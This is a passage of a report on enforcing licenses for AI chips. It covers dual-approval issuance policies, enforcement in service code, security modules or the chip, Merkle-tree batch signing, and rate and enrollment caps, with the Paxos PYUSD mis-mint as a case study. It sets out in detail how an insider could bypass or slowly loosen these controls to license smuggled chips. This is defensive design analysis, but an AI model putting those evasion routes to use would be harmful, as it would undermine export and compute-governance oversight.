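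A foreign intelligence service might also find it more efficient to target the person both approvers report to. Republic World reports that on November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent inquiry into whether foreign intelligence had targeted its chief executive. China has called the accusations groundless, and nobody has found that the chief executive knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that company secrets leaked.

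Aarne and Petrie would separate duties in chip production for similar reasons. They would station a representative of each major bloc at every factory and have someone other than the manufacturer test the security processors. If the blocs could not agree on a design, a device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differed. Other countries could trust that device as long as they believed the two blocs would not collude.

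Nobody should be able to give orders to both approvers, and the two should not depend on the same records. Having different employers is a rough proxy for these conditions. Approvers from two subsidiaries of one company would not meet them. Approvers from two US agencies would meet them for most purposes, since the agencies have separate managers, computer systems and budgets, but a president could instruct both.

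Using an approver from outside the regulator also takes time. For an ordinary shipment, two people from the regulator may be enough, because the factory list and customs records already come from outside the regulator. Policy changes and new keys are rare enough to justify waiting for an outside approver. Restarts are also rare, but a million idle chips at $2 an hour each would cost their owners $48 million a day, so the outside approver would have to be on call.

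In a purely American scheme, pressure from the top of the government would be the hardest to resist. A foreign co-approver could resist it, but Congress would probably not give another country a veto over American chips. Independent officers like those at the DNS root would be easier for Congress to accept. They would not answer to an agency head, although a court could still order any who lived in the United States to sign.

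## How is an approved policy made binding on the issuing service?

Two people with different employers might approve a new issuance policy and record their approvals in the licensing authority's ticket system, but the ticket has no effect on the software. An administrator who can edit the running service can then load a different policy, and the ticket will still show two approvals. Microsoft's online store had a similar gap, and it sent testers gift cards that nobody meant them to receive.

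An approval binds the service only if the component that signs the licenses, or the one that accepts them, checks for the approval and stops if it is missing. That check could be in the service's own code, in the hardware security module that holds the issuing key, or in the chip. In each case, the policy has to be exact enough for a machine to apply.

### An example policy

No licensing authority exists, so the draft below is only an illustration. It assumes a million chips of the type Petrie described in 2024, running at 1.7 GHz.

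| Rule | Draft of policy 14 |
|---|---|
| Eligible register entries | Status "active", with two approvals less than 365 days old |
| Maximum allowance per license | 10^15 clock cycles (about 6.8 days) |
| Minimum interval per chip | 6 days since the chip's last license |
| Required attestation | A report that the chip signs over a fresh nonce, showing current firmware and no unused license |
| In force | January 1 to March 31 |

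The rules depend on each other. A chip licensed for 6.8 days of work every 6 days would collect about 414 days' worth in a year, and its owner could save the surplus for use after the authority stopped issuing licenses. The attestation rule limits this because a chip with a whole license in reserve can't get another, so an owner could hold at most slightly less than two licenses per chip.

### From draft to force

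The authority would first run the draft on a copy of the service that has no access to the issuing key. The copy would replay about a million requests from the past week and compare each decision with the live service's.

If 1% of the chips lost power that week and asked for new licenses when they restarted, the draft would refuse about 8,800 of those 10,000 chips, because they had received their last license less than six days before. A report grouping the changed decisions by cause would make it clear to the approvers that the interval rule blocks chips that restart after a power cut. The drafter could then let a chip renew early if its attestation shows a restart since its last license. An honest owner would get no extra allowance from this exception, because the chip lost the rest of its old allowance when the power went off.

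A replay covers only the requests owners made last week, so the test also needs artificial requests that the policy must refuse, such as one from a blocked chip or one with a copied attestation. An insider who drafts the policy could still hide an exception that no test request triggers, such as a tenfold allowance for device IDs that end in certain digits. The exception would not appear in the report of changed decisions, and approvers could find it only by reading the policy. The policy should therefore be a short list of fields and numbers, in a format that does not allow program code.

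Each approver then computes a fingerprint of the exact file on his own device and signs that fingerprint, so that nobody can change a digit afterwards without invalidating the signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for a similar check on updates to the rules inside an AI chip. The device receiving the update computes its fingerprint, checks the attached signatures, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures from different signers on its list. An issuing service could use the same procedure with *k* = 2.

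That check counts names on a list of approvers, so an administrator who could enter his own key under two names could give both approvals himself. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the policy. Petrie and Aarne also mention that an update could change who may approve later updates. Two careless approvers could therefore pass a policy that lets one person approve the next. Keeping the list in a separate file that takes more signatures to change would prevent that.

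Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for larger changes, with a supermajority for a new version of the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. In the example, changing the interval from six days to five could need fewer signatures than dropping attestation.

The policy also needs its number inside the signed text. Policy 13 still has two valid signatures after it is replaced, and an insider might try to reinstall it if it was looser than the current policy. To prevent this, the service should refuse any policy with a lower number than the one it has.

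The new policy would take effect in stages, perhaps applying to 1% of chips on the first day (about 1,470 renewals), then to 10%, then to all. A chip that renews on the sixth day has about 19 hours of allowance left, so staff would have most of a day to correct a wrong refusal before the chip stopped. The approved text should also include the schedule and the method of choosing the chips. Otherwise, whoever runs the release could leave a favored customer on the old policy indefinitely.

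The conditions an approved change depends on can change before its release. Phala, a company that hosts attested programs, puts a waiting period before certain approved changes and advises customers to simulate a change again before executing it. For a license policy, repeating the simulation means replaying the latest requests on the last day of December.

If the approvers did not replace or extend policy 14 by March 31, a million chips could stop working within about two weeks, so someone has to start drafting the next policy well before the quarter ends.

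### Where the check could be

| Place of enforcement | What an insider could still do | Main cost | What must be fixed at manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own code | Change the code, or use the issuing key without it | Little beyond writing the check | The issuing public key, as in any design |
| Hardware security module or attested program | Supply a false register or time, or get a bad program signed | Writing and auditing a small program, and running enough modules | Nothing more in the AI chip |
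| The AI chip | Misuse a working key within the limits of its certificate | New firmware or circuits, and a long wait for older chips to leave service | The approvers' public keys, the certificate check, memory and a trusted clock |

### In the service's own code

AWS's *Cryptographic Signing of Licenses* describes a working service of this kind that Amazon's cloud business runs for software licenses. A program called License Manager writes out what the customer may use, and Amazon's key management service signs the text with a private key. The key never leaves that service, so nobody can copy it from License Manager.

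However, the key service does not apply the license rules. According to AWS, a caller with permission to sign can submit either a message or only its fingerprint. A fingerprint doesn't reveal whether a license allows 10^15 cycles or 10^18. If a chip-licensing authority used the same arrangement, an insider with signing permission could use a short script to bypass the issuing service and every rule in its policy.

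Requiring several people to approve each use of the key would stop that script. AWS offers this option in CloudHSM, its rented hardware security modules, but each signature would need its own approval, and the example fleet needs 147,000 signatures a day. CloudHSM can also require several approvers for sharing a key, exporting it in encrypted form or changing its attributes, which is practical because those actions are rare. The owner sets the number of approvers when generating or importing the key, so the authority would have to decide on it before creating the issuing key.

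Enforcing the policy in code prevents an ordinary engineer from loosening it alone, if two people must approve every change to the code. But it does little against the administrators who control the servers and the signing permission, and they are the people a smuggler would most want to bribe.

### In the module

Yubico, which makes small security devices, sells a module that checks the contents of what it is asked to sign. Yubico's *Deploy for OpenSSH Certificates for Host Login* explains how to use it for certificates that let people log in to servers. The module stores a template of limits. In Yubico's example, a certificate may last no more than ten hours from the current time and may not name "root", the user with full control of the server. If a request names "root", the module returns an error instead of a signature. A module that checked licenses could likewise refuse to sign one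 with an allowance above 10^15 cycles.

Yubico's instructions also show how an insider might get around a template. The module takes the time from a signed timestamp sent with the request. In the example, the tool that prepares the request also uses the timestamp key, so whoever runs that tool can claim any time. The request also specifies which template to apply, so someone with permission to store templates could add a looser one and specify that. A key with ordinary signing permission can sign without a template, and the first example on the page uses one to produce a certificate that is "valid forever". An authority would have to create its issuing key without that permission.

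A template of this kind can't look up a chip in a register. For that, the authority would need to run its own program inside the module, as some of Entrust's hardware security modules allow. Entrust's *CodeSafe 5 Application Authentication* describes how an owner can restrict a key to programs that carry a particular signature. The issuing key would then work only for a program that does the following:

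1. It accepts a policy only if the policy has two valid approvals, a higher number than the last one and an expiry date that hasn't passed.
2. It checks each request against the policy and the register.
3. It writes the license itself and signs it. (If it accepted a ready-made fingerprint, it would have the same weakness as the cloud key service.)

An administrator of the surrounding servers could still withhold requests or switch off the module, but could not obtain a license that the policy forbids.

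The insider's best target would then be the key that signs the program. Entrust ties the issuing key to that signing key and not to one version of the program, so anyone who can sign a replacement program can leave out the first step. The authority should therefore put the signing key under dual control too. Entrust checks dates when it validates a program, which happens when someone loads or starts it. A certificate that expires later might not stop a program already running, so the program itself has to check the policy's expiry date at every request.

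The people who can rebuild a module also have power over the policy. Entrust's *Access Control* describes a set of smart cards, a minimum number of which must be present to change the security configuration or authorize recovery. If two employees of one department hold enough cards between them, it may not matter much that the policy approvers work for different employers.

An attested program can do a similar job on an ordinary server. It runs in a protected area of the processor, and the processor produces evidence of which program is running. Microsoft publishes a framework for building services this way. *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes how members change such a service by voting. A member submits a proposed change, members send signed ballots, and the framework counts them under a set of rules called the constitution. When there are enough votes in favor, the framework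 applies the change and records it in a ledger. No administrator has to copy the decision from a ticket into a configuration file, which avoids copying errors.

A ballot in this framework is a small program. It can check every field of the proposal against the values the voter expects, which amounts to approving the exact text, or it can be a single line that accepts anything. The constitution can set different voting rules. Microsoft's *Governance* gives an example with four equal members, where a strict majority is three votes. With two members, the same rule would require both. An accepted change takes effect immediately, so a staged release would work only if the stages were written into the policy.

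AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* lists the key operations that Amazon's cloud can restrict to an attested program. They include decrypting data and generating new keys, but not signing, which licensing needs. An authority could work around this by encrypting the issuing key and letting only the attested program decrypt it. The program would then hold the issuing key in memory and sign licenses itself. Changing the conditions on the decryption key would also need two approvals, because an administrator who could edit them alone could name a different program.

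Signing capacity would be a modest expense for chips of the 2024 type, since a million of them on weekly licenses need fewer than two signatures a second. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need about 1,700 a second, which may take several modules in parallel, although the program would have to check the policy only once per chip. The larger expense is probably paying people to write and audit the module's program, and to do so again whenever it changes.

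### In the chip

If someone steals the issuing key, the module's rules no longer matter, and only the chip can reject a bad license. The chip could check each license against a delegation certificate, a short-lived file in which the approvers authorize a working key and state what that key may do. The approvers' keys would stay offline, as at the DNS root.

Entrust's modules already check a chain of this kind before running a program. The module's firmware contains a root certificate, through which Entrust vouches for a developer's key. The developer's key vouches for the key that signs the program, and can stay offline except when the developer creates a new signing key. An AI chip could treat a license in much the same way:

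1. It checks the approvers' signatures on the certificate, using public keys that the manufacturer built in.
2. It confirms that the certificate covers this chip, has not expired, and has a number at least as high as any it has accepted before.
3. It checks the license's signature against the working key that the certificate names.
4. It refuses the license if the allowance is above the certificate's maximum.

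A certificate can't list a million device IDs, but a Merkle tree, a standard cryptographic technique, could represent the whole list with one fingerprint. The authority combines the fingerprints of all the approved IDs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains, and puts it in the certificate. Each license includes about 20 intermediate fingerprints, or 640 bytes, which the chip uses to confirm that its own ID was on the list. An insider with the working key could not then license a chip that the approvers had left off. If the certificate named a production batch instead, the key would work for every chip in the batch, including stolen ones.

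That precision requires more frequent signing. The officers at the DNS root meet every three months, which would be too seldom for a fleet that enrolls four lots of chips a week. The approvers would have to sign a new list perhaps once a week, or new chips would stand idle until the next signing.

Expiry is harder for a chip to enforce than the other limits, because Petrie's chips have no trusted clock. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate security processor that either has a trusted clock or counts clock cycles. They point out that, with a cycle counter, an owner could save up licensed time by leaving the chip idle. A three-month certificate would last six months on a chip that ran half the time.

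The same processor could make an owner install new rules. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each license sets the lowest version of the rules that a chip may run, and a chip with an older version stops. An owner can then ignore an update only until the current license expires, which would be about a week under the example policy, or three months with three-month licenses.

An insider who held the working key could still license any chip on the list, up to the stated allowance, until the certificate expired. That is much less than a thief could do with a stolen issuing key in Petrie's designs. But a smuggled chip with a false enrollment would also be on the list.

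A firmware update might add the certificate check to chips of the 2024 type, if the chip maker agreed to sign the update, but chips of the 2025 type would need new circuits. Petrie assumes that nothing outside a security block is trustworthy, so every block would have to check the certificate itself. A signature checker with about 9,000 logic gates makes up most of a block. The block could probably use that checker for both the certificate and the license, so most of the extra area would go to memory and comparisons.

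New circuits also take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding their hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that chips without it would remain useful for frontier development for 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. A certificate check in hardware would probably face similar delays, and a mistake in the certificate's format would be permanent in chips already made.

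An authority should therefore start with the module, which works with chips exactly as Petrie describes them. The authority could then ask manufacturers to add the certificate check to later generations, mainly to defend against theft of the key.

### A true policy and a false register

Petrie wrote in 2024 that smuggled chips would need false license applications. None of these mechanisms can detect a false application. If the register is an ordinary database, an insider can also edit it without tampering with the module.

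Signatures on the register would prevent this. The two people who approve a shipment already sign a statement with a fingerprint of its device IDs, and the module could refuse any chip that isn't covered by such a statement. The insider might then supply an old copy of the register, with genuine signatures, from before the authority blocked a stolen chip. If the copies were numbered, the module could reject an old one, but only if it had already received a newer one. Keeping the register inside the attested program would be safer. The program would apply each change in order and return a signed receipt, so an employee who ordered a chip blocked and got no receipt would know that someone had held up the order.

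After that, the insider would have to deceive or corrupt the approvers. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), a paper from an industry group that promotes protected computing, warns that running a program in a protected environment with attestation "may not be sufficient" to meet every requirement. Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether the data it receives are true. If two approvers accept a shell company as a genuine buyer, the module will correctly renew the licenses of all the company's chips.

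A policy can at least require recent evidence. The example could add a rule that an entry must show a site inspection within the past year, and the module would not renew any chip whose inspection was older. But the module would check only the date an inspector had entered, and an inspector could enter that date without making the visit.

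## How much damage do batch limits and rate caps prevent?

A limit on quantity still applies when a dishonest buyer has deceived both approvers, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the buyer correctly. A licensing authority could limit how many chips one approval covers and cap the number of licenses or enrollments in a given period. Petrie's papers propose neither, but his designs specify enough numbers to calculate what such limits would achieve.

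### One approval for a million licenses

Two people can approve a million licenses at once by signing a single fingerprint. The method is the Merkle tree, or hash tree, that could also put a list of device IDs into a certificate. With only eight licenses it would work like this:

1. Software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each license. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes long.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns eight fingerprints into four.
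3. It repeats this until one fingerprint remains, the root of the tree.
4. Each approver computes the root on his own computer and signs it.

To show a chip that license 3 was in the batch, the authority sends the license along with three fingerprints: those of license 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The chip hashes license 3, combines the result with each fingerprint in turn, and checks that the final result matches the signed root. If anyone has changed a digit of the license, the result won't match and the chip rejects the license. An insider also can't add a license after the approvers have signed the root, because nobody knows how to find another license that leads to the same root with a modern hash function.

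Doubling the batch adds only one fingerprint to each proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a batch of a million licenses needs proofs of 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need a billion licenses, with proofs of only 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

Petrie's 2024 chip checks for a signature on the license itself, so it would need a firmware update to check such a proof. The authority could avoid the update by giving the full list of licenses and the signed root to a module with no network connection. The module would rebuild the tree, check that its root matches the approved one, and sign each license separately. At an assumed 1,000 signatures a second, signing a million licenses would take about 17 minutes.

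### Approving licenses before chips ask for them

Whether people can approve licenses in advance depends on how the chip prevents reuse. In Petrie's 2024 design, the authority knows everything in a license beforehand, so it could draw up next week's licenses today, have two people sign the root, and keep the issuing key offline the rest of the time, where a thief could not reach it over the internet.

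Approving licenses in large batches lets chip owners stockpile them. If the authority approved a whole quarter at once, each chip would need 14 licenses of 6.8 days each, and its owner could keep running it for up to 95 days after a government ordered a halt. That is slightly worse than a single 90-day license, so it defeats the purpose of short licenses.

The authority could instead keep the signed licenses on a server and release them one at a time, each after receiving an attestation that the chip had used the previous one. An insider who ran that server couldn't create a license, but he could give a favored customer all 14 at once. If the batch covered one week, he could hand out only one or two per chip.

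Each chip needs a spare license, because a chip that lost power without one would sit idle until the next batch. But if the authority sent every chip a spare every week, a careful owner would accumulate 52 spares per chip in a year. The authority should use each chip's attestation of the highest license ID it has used to send only enough licenses to bring the chip back to one in use and one in reserve.

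Chips that use random nonces rule out most of this, because the authority can't sign a license until the chip sends its nonce, and the key has to be online whenever a chip might send one. The authority could collect nonces during the day and sign them every night, but a site that lost power in the morning would be idle until that night. Two people can instead approve a permission in advance, such as "each of these million chips may have up to two licenses this week", which the module then applies to requests as they arrive.

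The exception is the kind of security block in the 2025 paper that builds its nonce from a fixed ID and a counter. Anyone who knows both can predict future nonces, so the authority could sign licenses for these blocks ahead of time with an offline key, though the same risk of stockpiling would remain. This helps only if every security block on the chip is counter-based, and Petrie wants to mix several kinds so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

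If the chip allows either method, signing licenses offline in weekly batches looks safer than keeping the signing key always online. Weekly batches delay a shutdown by about a week, but a stolen key would do far more harm than that delay.

### What the approvers of a batch should see

Nobody can read a million licenses, and a signed root is just 32 bytes of apparent nonsense. The approvers need a page that says how this batch differs from the last one. An invented example, for a week in which the fleet took in four lots of 1,000 chips:

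| Batch 27 | Number |
|---|---|
| Licenses | 1,000,150 |
| Chips added since batch 26, from four approved lots | 4,000 |
| Chips added without an approved lot | 0 |
| Chips removed | 3,850 |
| Licenses with a different allowance from last week's | 0 |
| Largest increase for one owner | 2,000 |

The totals for each owner whose number of chips had changed would go below that, probably in a dozen lines. The third row matters most because two people already approved each lot when it was enrolled, so a chip in the batch without that approval is either a mistake or a fraud. Each approver's own computer should produce the page from the actual list and the approver's own copy of last week's list, since a page supplied by the issuing service could mislead both approvers, as Safe's web page misled the signers at Bybit.

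A list of differences hides old errors, though. If a smuggled chip got into batch 1, its entry is unchanged in every later batch, so a person will review it again only if register entries expire.

Limiting the size of a batch limits the damage one bad approval can do. Suppose someone types an extra zero and the approvers miss it, so that every license allows 10^16 clock cycles instead of 10^15. Each chip in the batch can then run for 68 days. If the batch covers the whole fleet, the government cannot halt any chip for two months. If it covers 10,000 chips, the same mistake affects one chip in a hundred.

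Smaller batches would give reviewers more batches to read. Batches of 10,000 chips would come to about 15 a day, which three pairs of reviewers could handle at five batches per pair. Batches of 1,000 would come to 147 a day and need thirty pairs, and the reviewers would be nearly back to approving routine renewals. It would be better to put the 996,000 unchanged chips in one large batch and the 4,000 new ones in small batches for people to study. Software would compare the large batch line by line with last week's and catch the extra zero.

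### What a cap on all licenses leaves open

With nonce-based chips and an online key, the authority can also cap the rate at which the module signs. The usual method is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens a day until it is full. Each license uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty the module refuses. In any period of *T* days the module can therefore sign at most

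*B* + *rT*

licenses: the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, plus those that arrived. Under Let's Encrypt's limit on new orders, for example, an account can place 2,700 on its first day (a full bucket of 300, plus 2,400) and 2,400 a day after that.

The cap has to sit above honest demand, and an insider can use the difference. If *N* chips each need a license every *L* days, honest demand is *N*/*L* licenses a day. With headroom *h*, the cap is (1 + *h*)*N*/*L*, which leaves *hN*/*L* a day to spare. Each illicit chip needs 1/*L* licenses a day. Dividing one by the other gives the number of illicit chips that an insider could keep running without ever hitting the cap:

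(*hN*/*L*) ÷ (1/*L*) = *hN*

The license length has dropped out. For a million chips and headroom of 5%:

| License length | Honest demand a day | Spare licenses a day | Illicit chips they can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 6.8 days | 147,000 | 7,350 | 50,000 |
| 30 days | 33,300 | 1,670 | 50,000 |
| 90 days | 11,100 | 556 | 50,000 |

Shorter licenses make the cap look stricter relative to a single chip, but each illicit chip also uses up licenses faster. Petrie's threat model starts at 10,000 chips, so 5% headroom on a fleet of one million would let through five times as many chips as the hardware is supposed to prevent. Limiting illicit chips to 10,000 requires headroom of 1%, or 0.1% for a fleet of ten million.

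Headroom of 1% could be too small, because chips restart together when a building loses power and owners buy more of them. A fleet that grew by 20% a year would use up 1% headroom in about three weeks and 5% in about three months. If chips renewed independently of each other, 1% would cover nearly all the random variation in the daily total, which would be about 0.3% on a typical day.

The cap also leaves an insider more room whenever honest owners switch chips off. If the cap is set at 1.05 million chips' worth and a tenth of the million chips are idle, an insider has room for 150,000 chips instead of 50,000.

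If the cap rises automatically with each enrollment in the chip register, nobody has to guess how many chips will be added. However, each false enrollment also raises the cap by exactly enough to license the false chip.

A cap on the whole fleet can also do harm. If the module serves requests in the order they arrive, an insider who uses up the cap early in the day leaves honest owners without licenses, and their chips stop. If several modules sign in parallel, they have to share one count, because four modules that each enforced the full cap separately could together sign four times as many licenses as the approvers intended.

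So a fleet-wide cap is mainly useful against large-scale theft, such as an attempt to license half a million chips in a week. It would do little to hinder an insider who is willing to work slowly and stay under the cap.

### Caps per chip and per owner

Once the service limits each chip to its own ration, the 50,000 spare licenses become much harder to use. Under the 2024 design, each license is for a specific chip, so a smuggler with unregistered chips cannot use surplus licenses issued for registered ones and has to get his own chips enrolled.

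A ration is less secure under the 2025 design because Petrie's main security block stores no secret it could use to sign its request. Suppose 2% of the registered chips have broken down and their owners haven't reported it. A dishonest owner, or an insider acting in an owner's name, could submit nonces from 20,000 smuggled chips as if they came from the broken ones. To prevent this, another part of the chip would have to sign each batch of nonces with a key that never leaves it.

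Limits per owner contain this kind of substitution. If owners can get 5% more licenses than they have chips, an owner with 2,000 chips can get 100 extra, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need the help of about 100 such owners, or access to their accounts. But the same percentage would give an owner with 400,000 chips 20,000 extra licenses, which is too generous. Large owners should get a smaller percentage, or none, because in a normal week nobody needs more licenses than they have working chips.

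A new owner needs a tighter limit than an established one. The authority might allow a company 1,000 chips until an inspector has visited, which would force a smuggler who wanted 10,000 to set up ten convincing shell companies instead of one.

### Capping enrollment

None of these license caps stops a chip that an insider has falsely enrolled, because the service counts it as honest demand. The authority therefore needs to cap enrollments directly. If an insider can add *E* false chips a day and *D* days pass before someone discovers them, the illicit fleet can't exceed

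*E* × *D*

plus whatever burst the enrollment bucket allows. (How to shorten *D* is a question about checks, which do a different job from caps.) With 550 replacements a day and 10% headroom, the cap would be 605 a day, of which 55 are spare:

| Time until discovery | If the insider uses only the spare 55 a day | If he uses the whole cap of 605 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,650 | 18,150 |
| 150 days (roughly the Microsoft case) | 8,250 | 90,750 |
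| 520 days (roughly AT&T's first detection) | 28,600 | 314,600 |

The right-hand column is an upper limit that an insider would rarely reach. He would have to crowd out every honest buyer to use the whole cap, and those buyers would complain that their new chips were sitting idle. He could get closer to the limit in a month when few chips are arriving for honest buyers.

If discovery took as long as it did at AT&T, the authority could leave room for only 19 false enrollments a day, about 3.5% headroom, to keep the illicit fleet under 10,000. If it found false entries within a month, it could leave room for 333 a day. Halving the time to discovery shrinks the illicit fleet as much as halving the spare enrollments does, without making honest buyers wait. Entries that expire after a year also limit *D*, provided the people who re-approve them look at new information. Even after discovery, the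 chips would run for another 3.4 days on average, until their last weekly licenses ran out.

Chips arrive in shipments, which makes a daily cap hard to set. A bucket large enough to admit a shipment of 10,000 at once would also admit a false shipment of that size, which alone would reach Petrie's threshold. The authority could instead enroll a large shipment gradually. At 550 chips a day, 10,000 would take 18 days, with an average wait of nine. At the assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost the owner about $4.4 million. That is harder to justify for an established company's tenth purchase than for a company's first, when an inspector could visit after the first 1,000 chips are running. Much of the wait may cost nothing, though, because a data center takes weeks to install 10,000 chips anyway.

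Unblocking should have its own cap, much lower than the cap for new chips, because an authority that restores a few chips a day has no reason to let anyone restore 600.

### Restarts

A data center with 100,000 chips of the 2025 type needs 100,000 new licenses after a power outage, about two thirds of what the whole fleet uses in a day. Issuing them from the spare 7,350 licenses a day would take nearly two weeks. The bucket has to hold at least 100,000 tokens for the site to restart immediately.

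An insider can then withdraw those tokens without any power cut. With 100,000 weekly licenses, he could run 10,000 smuggled chips for 68 days. He can't do this often, because the bucket needs 13.6 days of unused headroom to refill, and the long-run average stays at *hN*. But the burst is in addition to whatever he gets from the steady headroom.

The authority could keep the restart tokens in a separate bucket for each site, so that a power cut in Texas allows restart licenses only for chips in Texas. It could also shorten restart licenses. If each lasted one day, a full withdrawal would yield 100,000 chip-days instead of 680,000, and legitimate chips would return to weekly licenses the next morning.

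A token bucket works only if it counts allowance, meaning clock cycles or operations, rather than licenses. If it counts licenses, a one-day license and a five-year license each use one token, so an insider would choose the five-year license.

The 2024 design needs far less burst capacity because the authority has days to replace the spare license a chip uses up when it restarts.

### Staying under the limit

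A limit on single requests has to come with a limit on their total over a period such as 30 days. If an authority required a second approval only for exceptional licenses that cover more than 100 chips, an insider could file 100 requests for 99 chips each and license 9,900 chips by himself.

The effect of a cap depends on how the service adds up the total. OpenZeppelin's *Rate Limiter*, the documentation for a software library that blockchain developers use, describes the token bucket and two alternatives. A fixed window sets a quota for each period, such as 100 mints per hour, and resets when the period ends, so someone could use 100 at 11:59 and another 100 at noon. A token bucket with the same capacity and refill would allow about 103 in those two minutes. A cooldown lets through one full batch and then blocks everything for a set time, which might suit large exceptional licenses.

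An insider can also split requests among customers or, as Kvashuk did at Microsoft, among colleagues' accounts. Every license should therefore require a token from each of four buckets, for the chip, the owner, the employee and the fleet. New buckets should start empty, because otherwise someone could set up ten shell companies and get ten full buckets.

Refusals also give information to both the licensing authority and the caller. Chainlink's *CCIP v1.6.0 RateLimiter Library API Reference* documents a token bucket for transfers between blockchains, with two errors for refused requests. One reports that the request is larger than the bucket can ever hold, and the other that the bucket is too low at the moment, with the time to wait. A licensing authority would find the first much more suspicious, since no amount of waiting would make such a request succeed. But both errors also reveal how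 much the caller could have requested. The service could withhold that amount, which would be very useful to an employee testing the limits, and still give the waiting time, which an honest owner needs.

Another way around the cap is to raise it slowly. Suppose one employee is allowed to raise it by up to 5% on his own authority and does so every month. Each increase looks like routine maintenance, but after a year the cap is 80% higher. A cap that began at 1.05 million chips would then be about 1.89 million. Even if the honest fleet had grown to 1.2 million, that would leave room for about 690,000 illicit chips.

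Two approvers could make the same mistake gradually, by approving a small increase each month. Each request should therefore show last month's cap, the cap a year ago, and the demand the cap has to meet. Temporary increases should expire automatically. Otherwise, if the authority raises the cap for the opening of a large data center and forgets to lower it, the extra allowance remains available to anyone who notices it.

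The person bound by a cap shouldn't also set it. M0's *PYUSDx Specification*, which describes a digital token, lets one role issue tokens and another set each issuer's limit. It also lets an administrator grant and revoke every role, so the separation depends on how well that administrator is controlled.

### The $300 trillion mint

On October 15, 2025, the company Paxos mistakenly created 300 trillion units of PYUSD, a stablecoin it issues for PayPal. Each unit is a digital token that is supposed to be worth one dollar. Paxos creates ("mints") tokens when customers pay in dollars and destroys ("burns") them when customers take dollars out.

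DL News' *Paxos’ $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm’s trust charter bid* reports that a Paxos wallet burned $300 million of PYUSD, minted $300 trillion, burned that, and then minted $300 million. This order suggests that Paxos meant to mint $300 million the first time. Rekt's anonymous article *Paxos $300 Trillion Oopsie* gives an identifying code for each transaction, so anyone can look them up on the public ledger.

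The amount was too large by a factor of exactly one million. Falk points out in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the actual figure was 300 trillion) that the PYUSD contract counts in millionths of a token. An employee who expected to enter millionths would have typed 3 × 10^14 for $300 million. If the software expected whole tokens, it would have multiplied that number by a million again. Paxos has not confirmed this. The company called the mint an internal technical error and said it had dealt with the cause, but by the next day it had published neither an explanation nor a list of fixes, according to Protos' *Paxos’ 300 trillion fat finger raises concerns over PYUSD integrity*.

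A second approver might not have helped, because if both people thought the form took amounts in millionths of a dollar, both would have read 3 × 10^14 as $300 million and approved it. A cap enforced by the token's own program applies regardless of how anyone reads the form.

There appears to have been no such cap. CryptoSlate's *The day $300 trillion appeared and then vanished on Ethereum* quotes the security firm Quill Audits as finding that one key could mint and burn with no rate limit, no maximum amount and no second approval. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, also writes that a single account had unlimited power to mint. He works for Halborn, which sells advice on preventing such incidents, but the size of the mint supports his claim.

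Yet Paxos has written a contract with a rate limit. Fraxscan's *SupplyControl* (2025) shows its source code, which gives each minting address its own token bucket with a capacity and a refill rate. The bucket counts tokens rather than transactions, so one large mint uses up as much of the limit as many small mints with the same total. This copy was deployed on Fraxtal, another blockchain, on December 8, eight weeks after the mistake, so it doesn't prove that PYUSD on Ethereum used the same code in October.

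The limit in that code is optional, because the program skips the check when the refill rate is zero. If PYUSD was running this code in October, the mint could have succeeded only if someone had left the limit off for that address or set its capacity to 300 trillion or more. None of these accounts gives the setting. Quill Audits' "no rate limits" could therefore describe a program that lacked the feature or one in which nobody had turned it on, and neither would have stopped the mint.

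Fraxscan's copy has other properties that a licensing authority would want to avoid:

- Zero means unlimited. Someone who sets the refill rate to zero in order to stop an address from minting removes its limit instead. In a licensing service, zero or a blank should mean that nobody gets a license.
- One role can change any limit with immediate effect. The code imposes a delay, initially three hours, when the top administrator hands over his post, but none when a manager multiplies a limit by a million. (The role could belong to an account that needs several signatures, though the code doesn't require that.)
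- A new address effectively starts with a full bucket. Removing an address and adding it again refills it.

Falk also questions why the address, one of Paxos's everyday wallets, could mint at all. He argues that a separate address should have done the minting. By October 20, only five addresses had ever minted PYUSD, and the other four had created about $6.4 billion in total. A cap of $10 billion a day on each address would have blocked the $300 trillion mint but still allowed everything the other four had ever minted.

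A $10 billion daily cap would not have stopped Tether in 2019, when, according to DL News, the company mistakenly minted $5 billion of its stablecoin instead of $50 million. It would also have let a thief with the key take just under $10 billion a day. A loose cap protects well against an amount accidentally multiplied by a million, but does little against someone who knows the limit and stays below it.

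Paxos escaped the consequences of its mistake because it could undo it. The tokens never left its own wallets, and it burned them 111 blocks later, about 22 minutes by Falk's count. Paxos (2025) reports that it still converted to a federal trust charter on December 12. A licensing authority that issued a million oversized licenses could withhold any still on its servers, but it could not take back those that chips had already accepted.

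One remedy Falk suggests is a soft limit, under which larger amounts need more signers. In licensing, the service could then handle ordinary restarts alone and require two people to approve an exceptional one. Zach Ryan of Chainlink, quoted by CryptoSlate, would have the program compare every mint with the dollars held in reserve. The closest equivalent to a reserve in licensing is the number of chips that manufacturers report having made, minus those known to be scrapped. A module that capped the number of licensed chips at that total would catch invented device IDs and misplaced zeros in the number of chips. It would still allow a smuggled chip to be enrolled, because the manufacturer's count includes that chip.

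## Which checks would expose an insider who stays within the limits?

An insider who issues a few hundred improper licenses a week could stay below every rate cap. Catching them requires comparing records that should agree, or noticing unusual totals for one employee or one owner. The chip-licensing papers cover little of this beyond Petrie's proposal that chips attest to having used their earlier licenses, so most of the methods have to come from web certificates, accounting and factory quality control.

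### Records that have to agree

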